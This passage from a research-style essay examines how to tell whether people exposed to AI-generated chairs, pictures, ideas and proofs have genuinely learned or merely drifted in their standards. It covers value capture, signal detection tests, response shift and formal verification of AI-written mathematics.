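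We need some standard to judge whether even a sincere reason is a good one, and the old and new standards may disagree. The essay quotes a remark by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars that suggests an answer. Sellars thought that inquiry is rational because it can correct any of its claims, "though not all at once". People can likewise revise one part of their standards for reasons that depend on the parts they keep. The grader who stopped demanding three names from every tweet still wanted accurate lists, so she could defend the change to her earlier self in terms they both accepted.

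This works less well when a change leaves few of the old standards in place. Lee Sedol learned Go as an art. A young professional who thinks of it only as a search for the highest win rate might share too few standards with him for either to convince the other. Even if both explained their reasons carefully, it would be unclear whose standard was better.

### When a score replaces a value

A change of standards can be voluntary and reasonable and still leave a person worse off. One way this can happen is what Nguyen calls "value capture." Someone has rich or subtle values, or is still working them out, and her surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number. That version then dominates her decisions, and she doesn't adapt it to her own situation. *Value Capture in Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) gives the example of someone who joins a social media platform to connect with people and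 becomes obsessed with something much simpler.

Nguyen describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

People buy step counters for motivation and can take them off whenever they like. Some would approve of the change in their standards both before and after it, and they have a sensible reason to wear a counter, so the change would pass most of the tests so far. Nguyen thinks the harm comes from the kind of standard people adopt. A measure that has to work for millions of people must be easy to count and compare, so it can't fit any one person closely. He doesn't claim value capture is always wrong, since a ready-made standard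 saves effort and makes it easier to explain oneself to others.

Using a simple measure doesn't have to lead to capture, but people have to keep checking whether it gives them what they wanted from it. A walker might count steps for a few months and then ask whether she feels better and moves more easily. If not, she changes the target or drops it.

Interviews may not reveal a captured standard, because people can describe their values as they always did but apply them differently. Nguyen calls this application capture. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding while judging every paper she writes by its citations. The chair reviewers could likewise keep saying that they want comfort and beauty while approving whatever the reward model scores highest. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the reviewers' choices with their stated aims.

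One could defend Ammann's test by arguing that captured people have lost some of their ability to question the score. Many people have told Nguyen that they began wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that goal. If people do lose this ability, we should ask whether they still question the score, not only whether they are allowed to. Nguyen is undecided about whether the harm lies in lost autonomy. An earlier version of his paper argued that it did, but the argument did not hold up against objections from philosophers who stress how much even independent people get their values from others.

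### Agreement from different starting points

When people who began with different views and looked at different evidence end up agreeing, they may agree because they have all found something real. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used this idea in 1878 to explain what truth is. He described scientists who measure the speed of light in different ways, some from the movements of planets and moons and some with instruments on Earth. Their results differ at first but converge as each method improves. Hume had earlier used a similar idea about art, observing that Homer's poems, which pleased people in Athens and Rome, still pleased people in Paris and London two thousand years later.

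Shared pressure can also make people agree. Nguyen describes research on what happened when the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools. Before the rankings, the schools pursued different missions, and students had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most students came to treat the highest-ranked school as the best. A school that served a local minority community fell in the rankings if it kept to its mission, and then lost donations and applicants. The students' views converged mainly because they had all read the same list.

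Suppose three judges must choose between two standards, and each has a 70% chance of choosing the better one. If they judge independently, a unanimous choice is right about 93% of the time. If one shared influence decides all three verdicts and is right 70% of the time, the judges always agree, but their agreement is no more reliable than one judge's verdict.

Even people who have never met may share an influence. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to question whether those values are justified. If evolution made people everywhere favour their relatives because that helped their genes to spread, worldwide agreement that people ought to do so is weak evidence that they ought to. But a shared origin isn't always a problem, since evolution may also have made us wary of heights, which are in fact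 dangerous.

To count as independent, people who learn from AI systems would need to have different backgrounds and use systems with different training. If two illustration judges look at the same pictures, their standards will converge whatever the pictures are like. Their agreement on a new standard would be stronger evidence of improvement if they had used unrelated systems, unless developers had trained both systems on the same ratings.

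Demanding agreement can also penalise good standards. Nguyen suspects that the friend who introduced him to jazz would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he still valued exactly what she did. Groups also have good reasons to differ. Improvising comedians have learned to accept every suggestion and build on it, but this would be a bad rule for philosophers, whose work depends on criticism. Agreement is most useful for questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as whether a chair hurts people's backs.

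### Which criteria separate revision from drift

The most direct way to tell revision from drift is to look for a reason that others can check, because only revision has one. The other criteria help only in certain conditions.

| Criterion | Does it separate revision from drift? | What someone would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Approval afterwards | No, although regret is a warning | How often people regret changes that are known to be good or bad |
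| Approval beforehand | No, because people may refuse a good revision or agree to drift | What people said before any exposure, and how much they knew about what was coming |
| Aspiration | Only in part, because the hoped-for value may not exist | Whether people set out to learn and what gave them grounds to expect something |
| Qualified judges | Yes, if the judges have not drifted too | The judges' skill on cases with known answers, and what they have already seen |
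| Freedom to stop or redirect | No, because people can drift freely | Whether people tried to change course and what happened when they did |
| Checkable reasons | Yes | Whether the stated reason predicts choices in new cases and survives other people's checks |
| Convergence | Yes, if people reach agreement independently | Where people started, what each of them saw and whether they influenced one another |

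Value capture isn't in the table because it can fall on either side of the distinction. Someone can adopt a score for a good reason, such as the need for motivation, and still lose sight of what the score was for. To detect this, an observer would need to check whether the person still compares the score with her wider aims and adjusts it when they conflict.

A revision can also be a mistake. The grader might have dropped the three-name rule after reading an unusual batch of tweets. Her reason would be sincere and open to checking, but a colleague with a larger sample would find that it was wrong. Any change made for a reason counts as a revision, but it is an improvement only if the reason holds up when checked.

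Researchers have to start several of these observations before people encounter the system. They can't find out later what the chair reviewers would have said about a strange chair before seeing one, or assemble a panel of judges unfamiliar with the chairs once everyone in the trade has bought them.

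## Tests that separate learning from drift

Besides checking the reasons people give, researchers can test people's judgment directly. This is easiest when there is an outside check, such as whether a chair leaves people with a sore back, because researchers then know which artifacts a reviewer should have approved.

### Sensitivity and leniency

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell good things from bad ones from their overall tendency to say yes. When a reviewer judges chairs, for example, the theory assumes that each chair gives her some impression of its quality. Good chairs give better impressions on average, but the impressions of good and bad chairs overlap, so she sets a threshold and approves whatever falls above it.

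Let H be the share of good chairs she approves and F the share of bad ones. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.84) is about 1. Shares below a half give the same values with a minus sign, so z(0.31) is about −0.5. Her sensitivity, d′, and her criterion, c, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity is the distance between her average impressions of good and bad chairs. The criterion is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means she is lenient. Here is an invented example:

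| | Good chairs approved | Bad chairs approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the system's work | 69% | 31% | about 1 | 0 |
| After learning | 84% | 16% | about 2 | 0 |
| After drift | 84% | 50% | about 1 | about −0.5 |

Her approval of good chairs rises by the same amount whether she has learned or drifted, so a company that tracked only the good chairs could not tell which had happened. Her rejections of bad chairs distinguish the two, because they rise after learning and fall after drift.

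A change in c alone does not prove drift, however. Suppose the system has improved, so that 62% of its chairs are good instead of half. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 1 is about −0.5. She would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 69% under her old criterion. The researchers therefore need to know how many chairs were good and whether she could have noticed the improvement.

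They should also calculate d′ for each reviewer separately. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 98% of good chairs and 50% of bad ones, and a strict one approves 50% and 2%. Each has a d′ of about 2, but their pooled approval rates, 74% and 26%, give a d′ of only about 1.3. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments on feedback, which used these measures. Without feedback, people drew the line between blue and purple in different places, so the group's average answers made them seem worse at telling the colors apart than they were individually.

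Sensitivity depends on the chairs as well as the reviewer. If the system's later mistakes are subtler, her d′ on new chairs may fall even as her judgment improves, so both tests need many chairs of equal difficulty. With 50 good and 50 bad chairs in each test, a rise in d′ from 1 to 2 would be about 2.5 times its standard error, but with 20 of each it would be only about 1.6 times.

Tiredness can also hide learning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 images in one session and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first half and the second. One improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Some others seemed to have stopped paying attention. Testing reviewers when they are fresh, with a few very easy cases to check their attention, would reduce this problem.

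### New problems without the system

Someone who has learned from a system should be able to use what she learned without it. The furniture company could switch off its chair designer, ask reviewers to improve several uncomfortable chairs, and have other people sit in the results. If the reviewers have learned why some chairs support the back, their improvements should work better than before. Reviewers who have only grown fond of strange chairs may produce stranger ones, but these should be no more comfortable.

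This test needs a comparison group because people may improve just by practising the task. The problems must also be new enough that people cannot solve them by remembering an answer, as they could with memorised moves in Go.

A poor result is harder to interpret than a good one. Choosing the better of two chairs is easier than designing one, so a reviewer who designs a poor chair may still have learned enough to judge one. Giving her both tasks would show how much she understands.

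### Showing old artifacts again

Many judgments, such as whether an illustration is beautiful, have no outside check. But the company can keep a set of early pictures and mix them, unmarked, among the new ones. The old pictures have not changed, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge or the conditions in which she rates them.

If the illustration judge has drifted towards favouring glossy pictures, her scores for matte pictures should fall whatever their other merits. Scores should fall only for badly composed pictures if she has instead learned to see faults in composition. Comparing the scores can help distinguish the two changes, but they can look alike if most of the matte pictures are also badly composed.

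*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a case in which re-rating could not separate learning from drift. An annotator scored some images again after six months, and the agreement between her two rounds was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper attributes the inconsistencies to her growing sensitivity to errors in what the images represented, which would fit learning. She may also have changed how she used the scale, or looked more carefully because the second round was shorter.

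People's answers to the same question also vary for reasons that don't last. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), one annotator scored the same neutral chatbot reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. A second annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words. The paper classified only one of the inconsistencies it examined as a real preference that had not yet settled. Most of the rest came from people having no real opinion, forming one on the spot or responding to a feature of the rating task.

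The direction of the changes helps to separate noise from drift, since drift should push most changes the same way. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled rhetorical contrasts in research papers as annoying or not, with 80 hidden repeats. One kept 61 of her labels and the other kept 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. The second annotator found more of the contrasts annoying in a batch she labelled on another day, but her rate stayed flat within each batch. If her standard shifted at all, it seems to have shifted between sittings, so a smooth trend line would wrongly show a gradual change.

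### Sixty-three scientists and one unchanged idea

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a repeated item to check whether an AI system had improved. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. In each round, each person rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was repeated in the second round without their knowledge. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first set of ratings to tune how the system selected ideas.

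The AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. Subtracting the change in each person's rating of the unchanged idea left the AI-generated ideas 0.16 points lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain came from a change in people's standards.

The evidence for that change is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the unchanged idea's rating runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no average change. After the correction, the interval for the AI-generated ideas runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the real improvement could be larger than the original 0.29. The study shows that shifting standards can create the appearance of a small gain, but it does not establish that they did so here.

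It also shows that a single re-rating is unreliable. One researcher's score for the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before noise became an unlikely explanation. Averaging the changes across 20 repeated ideas would lower that threshold to about 1 point if the errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues repeated only one idea to keep the survey short.

The study also had no group that rated the human-written idea twice without seeing AI-generated ideas in between, so it cannot show whether the AI system contributed to the rise. The researchers may have grown familiar with the rating form, or the human-written idea may have looked better after a series of weaker ones.

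### Frozen references and unexposed panels

A company can also keep an old version of its system and have people rate its output alongside the new version's. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that people who rated language models became harder to please, so an unchanged product seemed to get worse. Their absolute scores shifted, but their comparisons between models did not. The shift affected all the models, so comparing them with unchanged models rated in the same period removed it.

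That correction works only if the shift affects all the artifacts equally. The illustration judge's new taste would lower her scores for matte pictures and raise them for glossy ones. If the frozen reference were matte, the new glossy pictures would look like an improvement because her change in taste would also affect the comparison.

A panel of similar people who have not seen the system's work can reveal such a shift. If the company randomly assigns some reviewers to see the chairs and others to see none, a difference in their later judgments is probably due to the exposure. The difference alone does not show who is right, because the reviewers who saw the chairs could disagree with the panel either because they have learned more or because they have grown used to strange chairs.

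Random assignment matters because individual reviewers differ so much. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), everything that changed from one fortnight to the next, including the agent's performance, explained 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Some reviewers were stricter than others on one type of question and more lenient on another, so a single adjustment for strictness would not have corrected their scores.

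The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer throughout, to separate a change in the agent from a change in the team. But if all the reviewers drift together, their agreement can make the drift look like a real change in the agent. An outside panel can check for this, provided its members have not picked up the same habits elsewhere.

### Teaching the reasons without the chairs

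The unexposed panel is more informative if some of its members hear the exposed reviewers' reasons without seeing the system's chairs. Suppose the reviewers now approve chairs with a gap in the backrest and explain that the gap lets people shift position during a long day. The researchers could teach this reason to these panel members using drawings of older chairs. If the reason accounts for the change, the panel members should start to approve other chairs with gaps. If the reviewers have merely grown used to gaps, their explanation should have little effect on the panel members' judgments.

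A bad reason can persuade people, especially when it comes from an expert. Another part of the panel should therefore hear equally plausible reasons that tests have shown to be false. If the judgments of both parts shift by the same amount, the researchers have measured the effect of confident explanations and learned little about the chairs.

The opposite error is to mistake unspoken knowledge for drift. For example, a panel given only a written account of AlphaZero's chess ideas would probably have learned very little, because even the researchers could not fully put those ideas into words. The exposed group's d′ can reveal this kind of learning if there is an outside check on its judgments. Without one, a panel's failure to respond to the reasons could mean either that the exposed group drifted or that it learned something it could not fully explain.

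### Showing the same artifacts in a different order

Two groups that see the same pictures in different orders can end up with different standards if the latest pictures influence them most. Suppose the pictures lie on a scale from 0 for matte to 10 for glossy, and everyone's standard starts at 5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each picture. One group sees ten matte pictures and then ten glossy ones, and ends at about 7.1. The other sees the glossy ones first and ends at about 2.9. Both groups have the same information, so neither has a reason to prefer more gloss than the other.

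If people are learning, the order in which they see the pictures should matter less once they have seen them all. Two groups that have each worked out why some pictures are better composed should largely agree, whichever pictures they saw first.

But order can also affect learning. A student who meets derivatives before the chain rule will understand more than one who meets them in reverse. To limit this effect, the researchers could reverse only features that don't depend on one another, such as the amount of gloss, and keep easy examples before difficult ones in both groups. They could also let everyone review the whole set before the final test. A balanced review should reduce both drift that depends on recent pictures and any advantage that came only from forgetting.

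Both groups could drift in the same way and still agree, because some effects of exposure do not depend on order. If seeing a style a hundred times is enough to make people like it more, both groups will like it equally because they will have seen it equally often.

### Predictions that events can check

Some questions of taste have consequences that people can check later. The reviewers could predict whether a buyer will still use a chair after a year, or whether children will return to a picture book without prompting. The researchers record each prediction as a probability and wait for the outcome. A simple score is:

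error = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25 either way. Reviewers who have learned should have a lower average error than they did before and than the unexposed panel does, whereas there is no reason to expect drift to lower their error.

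How well this test works depends on which event the reviewers predict. Sales are a poor check if the buyers have seen the same chairs as the reviewers, because a reviewer whose taste has drifted in the same way may predict their purchases very well. Whether people keep using a chair is a better check, and whether it gives them back pain is better still. Accurate predictions show that the reviewers understand the consequences, but someone still has to decide which consequences make a chair good.

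The main drawback of checking judgments against later outcomes is the wait. Zhang and colleagues had scientists rate how good ideas seemed, and say it would take long-term experiments to find out whether such ratings predict discoveries, publications or funding.

### Real change and changed answers

Researchers in management and medicine have long had to work out whether people's lives had changed or only their answers. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three types of change in 1976. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, explain them with the example of employees who rate their managers:

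- Alpha change is a real change in the managers' behaviour.
- Beta change is a change in how employees use the scale, so that behaviour they once rated 2 now gets a 3.
- Gamma change is a change in what they understand the question to mean, for example if a training course gives them a new idea of "leadership".

Health researchers call a similar problem response shift. Patients with a life-threatening disease sometimes report a stable or improving quality of life, even as their health declines. In 1999, Sprangers and Schwartz described three ways the meaning of such answers can change. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each. In recalibration, a patient who rates his back pain 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain 3 after learning from a kidney stone what severe pain is like. In reprioritisation, friendships may come to matter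 more to a person's quality of life than physical ability after a car crash. In reconceptualisation, someone who has been depressed may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

None of these categories separates learning from drift. The patient with the kidney stone has recalibrated because he knows more about pain, but the illustration judge might recalibrate merely because she has seen many glossy pictures. Vanier and colleagues define response shift as any change in people's answers that a change in the thing measured does not fully explain. By that definition, a reviewer who gives an old chair a higher score shows response shift whether she has discovered its merits or grown used to it.

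Bedeian and colleagues propose a way to correct for beta change. They ask people to rate both how things are and how they would like them to be, and assume that the ideal can serve as a fixed reference. If a person's ideal scores of 2, 3 and 4 become 3, 4 and 5, her use of the scale has probably shifted up by one point. The researchers then change her old rating of 2 for actual conditions to a 3 before comparing it with her new rating.

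This would fail with the illustration judge, because her ideal itself may have changed. The correction would treat her new taste as a new way of using the scale and remove it from the results.

### Asking people to rate the past again

In the "then-test", which Howard and colleagues introduced in 1979, people who have had a treatment rate both how they are now and how they were before it. They presumably use the same standard for both ratings, so the difference should show how much they have changed.

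*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) gives the example of Bill, a patient who visits his doctor six months after an operation. He rates his health 5 out of 10. He originally rated it 3, which suggests that he has improved by 2 points. Looking back, though, he now rates his earlier health 9, which suggests that he has got worse by 4. He also thinks he rated it 6 at the time, having forgotten how anxious he was.

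To correct for this, McPhail and Haines add the error in Bill's memory of his original rating:

(5 − 9) + (6 − 3) = −1

McPhail and Haines tested the method on 101 older hospital patients. In 83.2% of cases, the change patients perceived differed by a clinically meaningful amount from the change in their recorded ratings. After the correction, 7.9% still did. McPhail and Haines attribute much of the original disagreement to faulty recall.

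The correction makes this result less informative than it looks. In the difference between the corrected change and the recorded change, the patient's present rating and original rating both cancel out, leaving only:

rating they remember giving − rating they would now give their earlier health

The strong agreement therefore means that patients gave nearly the same answer to both questions. Perhaps their memory was faulty and their standards had not changed. But they answered the questions one after the other, so they may also have repeated their first answer or missed the difference between the questions. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, states that no valid method yet separates recalibration from errors of recall. It counts only differences of at least 10% of the scale as meaningful. Another study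 describes the difficulty in its title, *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*.

Re-rating artifacts avoids the main weakness of the then-test, which is its reliance on memory. The illustration judge can look at last winter's pictures again, whereas Bill can only remember last winter's pain. Asking the judge what score she gave the first time is still useful because it shows whether she knows that her standard has moved.

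### Whether the same score means the same thing

Measurement invariance is a statistical test of whether people's answers still relate in the same way to what a questionnaire measures. For each question i, the usual model is:

answer = τᵢ + λᵢ × trait + error

Here the trait might be a child's aggressiveness, λᵢ is how strongly question i reflects it, and τᵢ is the typical answer for a child at zero on the trait scale. If every λ stays the same over time, the questions still seem to measure the same thing. If every τ also stays the same, people give the same answers for the same level of the trait. If the spread of the errors stays the same as well, people are answering about as reliably as before.

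Murray, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Response Shifts in Teacher Reports*, applied this to 69 teachers in Zurich who rated 802 children before and after a programme on social and emotional skills. Teachers in some schools taught the programme, which might have made them more alert to bullying, while those in other schools did not. All three conditions held over time and in both groups, so the researchers found no sign that the programme had changed how teachers rated children.

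But the invariance test can miss a change that affects all the questions together. If the programme had made teachers more lenient on every question, in proportion to how strongly that question reflected aggression, this would have appeared in the model as better behaviour. An earlier evaluation had found less aggression in teachers' reports, no significant change in children's own reports and only a very small change in parents'. The children may have behaved better mainly at school, or the teachers may have become more lenient on every question, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations.

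Stored chairs remove this ambiguity because they don't change. If a reviewer's scores for them rise on every question, the change is in how she scores. The model can then show whether she has become more generous overall or has started to use one question, such as "Is it elegant?", differently from the rest.

A related method checks whether people have changed how much weight they give to each part of an overall judgment. Zhang and colleagues calculated how strongly scientists' scores for qualities such as originality and clarity predicted their overall scores. They found no significant change in the weights, which suggests that the scientists' priorities stayed much the same over those few weeks. If the chair reviewers' weights did change, researchers would still have to find out why.

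Interviews can help with that question. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 studies that used interviews or similar methods, found that patients often judged their health against their own past or against people who were worse off. Researchers in all 14 studies inferred that response shift had occurred. Response shift may be that common, or interviewers who look for it may rarely conclude that it is absent.

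### Criteria that change during grading

The practitioners in *Who Validates the Validators?* changed their criteria while grading a language model's output, which shows why one test is not enough. Two of them first required every name the model extracted from a tweet to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns.

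The raters may have realised that the rule was too strict for tweets, or they may have lowered the standard to suit the model. Re-rating would show that they had become more lenient, but not why. It would be better to explain the new rule to colleagues who had read the tweets but not the model's answers. If the tweets supported the change, these colleagues should be able to see why.

One participant twice gave an output a bad grade he did not think it deserved, to stay consistent with his earlier grades. Someone who recognises a repeated item may likewise repeat her earlier grade, which would make her standard seem more stable than it is. Hidden repeats work best when there are many items and a long gap between showings.

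According to the paper, more time would probably not settle people's criteria, because the criteria depend partly on the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. Criteria are even less likely to settle when the system is open-ended. Replacing the people with a language model would not necessarily help, because in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, models that wrote criteria also changed them after seeing outputs. A model used as a fixed reference would have to keep its original criteria.

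### One study that combines the tests

The furniture company could combine most of these tests in one study. First, 20 students would see the system's chairs and write down why their judgments changed, and furniture makers would test those reasons. A few weeks after the students saw the chairs, the company would recruit 250 design students who had never seen them and randomly assign them to five groups of 50.

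| Group | What its members do over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Original order | See 300 of the system's chairs in the order it made them |
| Changed order | See the same chairs with the strangest styles first, and easy examples of each style before difficult ones |
| Sound reasons | Study the reasons that passed the furniture makers' tests, illustrated with older chairs |
| False reasons | Study equally polished reasons that failed the tests, illustrated with the same older chairs |
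| Familiar chairs | See 300 ordinary chairs |

The last group gets as much practice looking at chairs as the first two, so the comparison is between strange and familiar chairs. At the end, the researchers tell the truth to the group that was given false reasons.

All the students take the same tests beforehand, straight afterwards and two months later:

- They say whether each of 80 chairs is comfortable. Half of the chairs passed a sitting trial and half failed, which gives each student's d′ and c. The chairs differ each time but are equally difficult.
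- They rate the same 30 stored chairs for overall quality, with ten unmarked repeats to measure noise.
- They explain ten of their verdicts. The researchers then show them new chairs to see whether the stated reason predicts what they choose.
- They improve three uncomfortable chairs without using the system, and other people sit in the results.
- They predict which of 20 new chairs people will still be using after six months.

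A study of this size could detect moderate learning. If d′ starts at 1 and the true change varies between students with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two groups' average changes would have a standard error of about 0.13. An extra gain of 0.4 in one group would be about three times that.

Before collecting any data, the researchers should write down how they will interpret each result:

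| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| d′ rises in both groups that saw the strange chairs, but not in the group that saw familiar ones | Broadening |
| d′ stays the same, ratings of stored chairs change, and sound reasons alone produce the same change while false ones do not | Revision |
| d′ stays the same, and ratings change only in the groups that saw the strange chairs and differ with the order | Drift |
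| d′ rises, but students also come to prefer strange-looking chairs that are no more comfortable, and their reasons do not predict their choices | Broadening and drift together |
| d′ rises in the groups that saw the strange chairs, but not in the group that studied sound reasons | Learning that the earlier students could not put into words |
| All five groups change by the same amount | Practice, tiredness or events outside the study |

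The fourth result may be the most likely with a real open-ended system. The system's chairs can teach people something about comfort while also changing their taste, so the researchers should report the two changes separately rather than classify the whole group as having learned or drifted. The tests two months later would show whether the change in taste had faded while the learning remained.

### What the study could not settle

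The comfort test would not separate revision from drift, because both can leave d′ unchanged. Suppose the reviewers come to think that encouraging people to sit together matters more in a chair than supporting the back perfectly. They can still tell which chairs are comfortable, but they now approve some that are not. If the company scored their approvals against comfort, it would record more mistakes.

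The group that studies sound reasons would help, because its members might reach the same view without seeing the strange chairs. But the furniture makers can test only whether the chairs encourage people to sit together, not whether company matters more than comfort. If the students agree that it does, the study shows that the reason persuades people who have not grown used to the chairs, but someone could still reasonably disagree.

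The study also depends on finding people who have not seen the system's work. Once the strange chairs are in every café, the few students who have never seen one may be unusual in other ways. People can also absorb a changed standard before a study begins. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, standards rose both within individual raters and between groups of raters who had joined at different times.

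The company can record people's judgments and reasons before it releases the first chairs. Years later, those records can help it judge whether opinions of the early chairs have changed. But they will not include opinions of chairs the system has yet to invent, and by the time those chairs exist, there may be no one left to judge them who did not grow up with the earlier ones.

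## AI-written mathematics and the standards of proof

Mathematicians can check part of their judgment without relying on anyone's taste. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It applies the same rules to every proof, so exposure to strange arguments can't change its standards the way exposure to gloss changed the illustration judge's.

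This check covers little beyond correctness, so people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, whether the result matters and whether anyone understands the proof. Their standards on these points can change, and an unfamiliar kind of proof has challenged them before.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map, which means every smaller map needs at most four. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that, whichever arrangement it contains, a four-colouring of a smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the whole map. This contradicts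 the supposition, so no map needs five colours. A computer took more than 1,000 hours to check the arrangements, and nobody could repeat that work by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof changed the concept of proof. Until then, mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read it through and check it. Nobody had surveyed this one, so belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment, in which people ran a program and trusted the machine.

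Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way to check a proof and was never part of what a proof is. On his view, mathematicians had gained a new way of checking proofs without changing their concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematics had always depended on experience in this way, because anyone who relies on a long hand calculation trusts that the person doing it made no mistakes.

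Mathematicians' acceptance of the proof was a case of broadening if Teller was right, or of revision if Tymoczko was right and they had good reasons for the change. It could also have been drift, if the proof stopped bothering them only because they worked with computers every day.

Later work gave mathematicians reasons to trust the theorem. In 1981, a student named Ulrich Schmidt found a mistake in the part of the proof done by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. In 1997, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a simpler computer-assisted proof with 633 arrangements. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, another proof assistant. Anyone can check these reasons, so someone who trusts the theorem because of them has not drifted. But many mathematicians accepted the theorem long before 2005, so Gonthier's proof can justify their change of mind but did not cause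 it.

Robin Wilson's history of the problem, *Four Colours Suffice*, describes a lecture by Haken's son where listeners over forty doubted the computer and those under forty doubted the 700 pages of hand calculation. This fits drift, because the younger listeners had more exposure to computers. It fits broadening equally well, because they may also have known more about how reliable computers were, and the mistake Schmidt found was in the hand calculation. Deciding between the two explanations would take a record of what the same mathematicians thought over the years, and why.

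### Thurston on understanding

None of the later checks gave people a short explanation of why four colours are enough. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston thought that the lack of such an explanation had troubled people, who had little doubt that the theorem was true but still wanted to understand it. He held that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that producing theorems is only part of this.

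In the 1970s, Thurston quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject, partly because they heard that he was leaving little for others to prove. His papers also assumed background that few readers had. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time teaching people how he thought, and many more of them went on to prove their own results. A fast source of correct theorems can evidently leave a field with fewer people who understand it.

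*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget the context of Thurston's essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example, so he was also defending himself. They objected in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published research.

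William Thurston noted that experts quickly believed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The version Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor closed in 1994. Understanding much of a proof doesn't guarantee that it is correct, and a computer can confirm that it is correct even if nobody understands it.

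### What a correct formal proof leaves open

A formal proof can be correct without proving the intended theorem. A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. Suppose someone writes the definition in Lean but forgets to exclude the number itself from its divisors. The sum for 6 is then 12, and for every number above 1 the sum is larger than the number. No number above 1 is perfect under this definition, so Lean will accept a very short proof that there are no odd perfect numbers above 1, but that proof doesn't settle the original question.

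Errors in research mathematics are harder to spot because the definitions are longer and depend on one another. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI system to look for subtle errors that made a Lean statement, or a definition it relies on, unfaithful to the published paper. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool for matching a paper's claims to its Lean statements. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. It treats the readable manuscript and the formal proof as answers to different questions, and leaves people to establish what the formal statement means.

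### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says that many of the proofs have Lean versions and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

The announcement gives no count of the Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports the repository's figure, that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative who said about 50% of the results came out without full verification. The figures may count different things or date from different times, but both come from OpenAI.

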